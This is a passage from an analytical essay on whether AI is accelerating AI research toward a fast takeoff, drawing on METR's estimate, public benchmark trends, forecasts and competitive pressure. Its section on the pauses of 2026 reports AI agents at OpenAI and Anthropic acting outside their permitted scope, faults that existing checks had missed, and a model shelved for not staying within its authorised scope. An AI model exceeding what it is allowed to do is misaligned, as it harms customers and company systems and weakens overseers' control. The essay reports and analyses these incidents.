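The best scores on the public version of the index have risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, with no clear further acceleration. The record rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in several measures in 2024 and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That acceleration came before AI wrote much of the companies' code, so progress can speed up without recursive self-improvement.

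The steady public trend is consistent with METR's result. A company that is behind can double its own pace without changing how fast the industry's best score rises. METR also counted unreleased models, including one that finished training in September or October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could reasonably be read as showing steady progress with a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal models rule this out. Public scores also lag behind the research, because developers need months to train, test and release a model. The models of September 2026 reflect a lot of work from early in the year, when Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research.

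Even a perfectly steady trend wouldn't show how much AI has helped. Suppose AI makes a company's research 50% more productive over a year, but the next 14 points take 50% more research than the last 14. The company still gains 14 points a year. It would gain the same 14 points if AI contributed nothing and it instead hired enough people and bought enough chips to do 50% more research. Companies kept progress steady in this way for years before AI could do much research. Distinguishing these cases requires an estimate of how fast the company would have advanced with the same staff and chips but no AI.

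How much AI already helps matters for a takeoff because the more it offsets the increase in difficulty, the less it would have to improve to push progress above its old pace. METR's estimate suggests that the effect is on the larger side at Anthropic, but nobody has published an equally thorough outside assessment of another developer.

Naam is again more sceptical. In a September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he reads OpenAI's data on real research tasks as roughly flat. He has good reason to prefer such data to benchmarks, because they come from work that researchers wanted done. If AI were becoming dramatically more useful for research, the improvement should appear in these data.

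But the companies describe their own data differently. OpenAI reports that success rates on tasks of several lengths generally rose between January and July 2026. At Anthropic, the success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, although a Claude model judged the results. Naam's reading is a good reason not to extrapolate from benchmarks, but it doesn't rule out a doubling at another company, especially when most of the help comes from people and AI working together.

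Better data could narrow the disagreement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff. This share should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it also rises when companies buy more chips for experiments. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that nearly all the evidence now comes from patchy, voluntary releases by AI companies. Those companies have commercial reasons to impress investors or reassure regulators.

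### The pauses of 2026

Several reliability failures directly slowed AI development in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic suspended part of their work after agents acted outside their permitted scope. These failures are relevant to P4 because the checks in use had missed serious faults in the agents' behaviour.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
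| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, from September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | No fixed end |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The September pause followed another incident, and OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

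A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year, so a single pause hardly affects the trend. Pauses would matter more if every new model led to one. When a model takes 20 weeks to develop, a two-week pause adds 10% to the development time. If AI cut development to two weeks and the pause stayed the same length, the pause would double that time. Investigations that require people could therefore limit a takeoff even if they barely slow progress today.

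The pauses also stopped less work than readers might expect from their names. In August, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research systems because it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. At Anthropic, two unreleased models finished training between August and October. A developer that shelves a product can also keep using the model for its own research if the developer's safety rules allow this, so the feedback loop may continue.

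OpenAI's September restrictions could have been a useful test of P2. If research slowed sharply when staff lost their most capable agents, those agents must have been contributing a lot. The comparison would be rough because the company also paused training, but it would be more informative than asking people how productive they feel.

### Would competition shorten a pause?

A company that pauses work gives its rivals time to catch up. If it is three months ahead, it loses about a sixth of its lead in a two-week pause. If AI made everyone's progress ten times as fast, a rival would make as much progress during that pause as it used to make in 20 weeks. The pressure to restart would therefore be greatest during a takeoff, when a mistake might also do the most damage.

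Anthropic similarly argues that a company could pause on its own immediately, but that this would mostly change which company leads. A wider pause would require several developers in different countries to stop and to verify that the others had stopped. Verification is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so.

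Competition doesn't always keep a company from pausing. OpenAI shelved an important model and accepted an open-ended pause despite a highly competitive market. A company also has selfish reasons to stop, since a model that doesn't stay within its limits could harm customers or the company's own systems. And rivals can have the same problem at the same time, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer, which reduces the advantage of continuing.

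*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Amodei also asked for a slowdown and for government regulation. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that President Trump rejected new rules, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Without a verifiable agreement, companies will probably keep pausing after serious incidents but will have a strong incentive to restart as soon as they can defend it.

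### What forecasters expect

Forecasts on this subject often disagree less than they seem to, because they concern different events. In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked about a threefold acceleration in AI progress. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, forecast in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) when an AI will train its own successor. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

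| Forecaster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in METR's pilot | Will AI progress become three times as fast by 2029? | 20% |
| Superforecasters in METR's pilot | The same | 8% |
| Clark, May 2026 | Will an AI model fully train its successor by the end of 2028? | Over 60% |
| Experts surveyed by the Institute, spring 2026 | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists? | 80% |
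| The same experts | If so, when? | Median of 2050 |
| Superforecasters surveyed by the Institute | If so, when? | Median of 2047 |

Clark could be right even if there is no fast takeoff. An AI might train its successor unaided but take as long as people do, or produce one that is only slightly better. The tripling of progress that METR asks about could happen without full automation, while people still make the important decisions. The Institute's definition covers occupations such as law and teaching, which AI doesn't need to master before it can speed up AI research.

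AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has a faster timeline. In it, AI makes algorithmic progress at the leading company 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. Mowshowitz considers METR's result several months ahead of that scenario. The comparison depends on how much of the doubling came from software, and the scenario isn't an estimate of how likely these speeds are. If training compute and software had contributed equally before, AI would already be making software progress an estimated 2.6 times as fast, close to the scenario's figure for January 2027.

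METR's estimate makes the superforecasters' 8% look low, but it doesn't settle the 2025 pilot's question because it concerns one company and has a wide range. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, forecasting a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. The Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These errors are a reason to give more weight to faster forecasts for the next year or two. They are weaker evidence for a tenfold acceleration, which would require AI to take over much of the work that people still direct.
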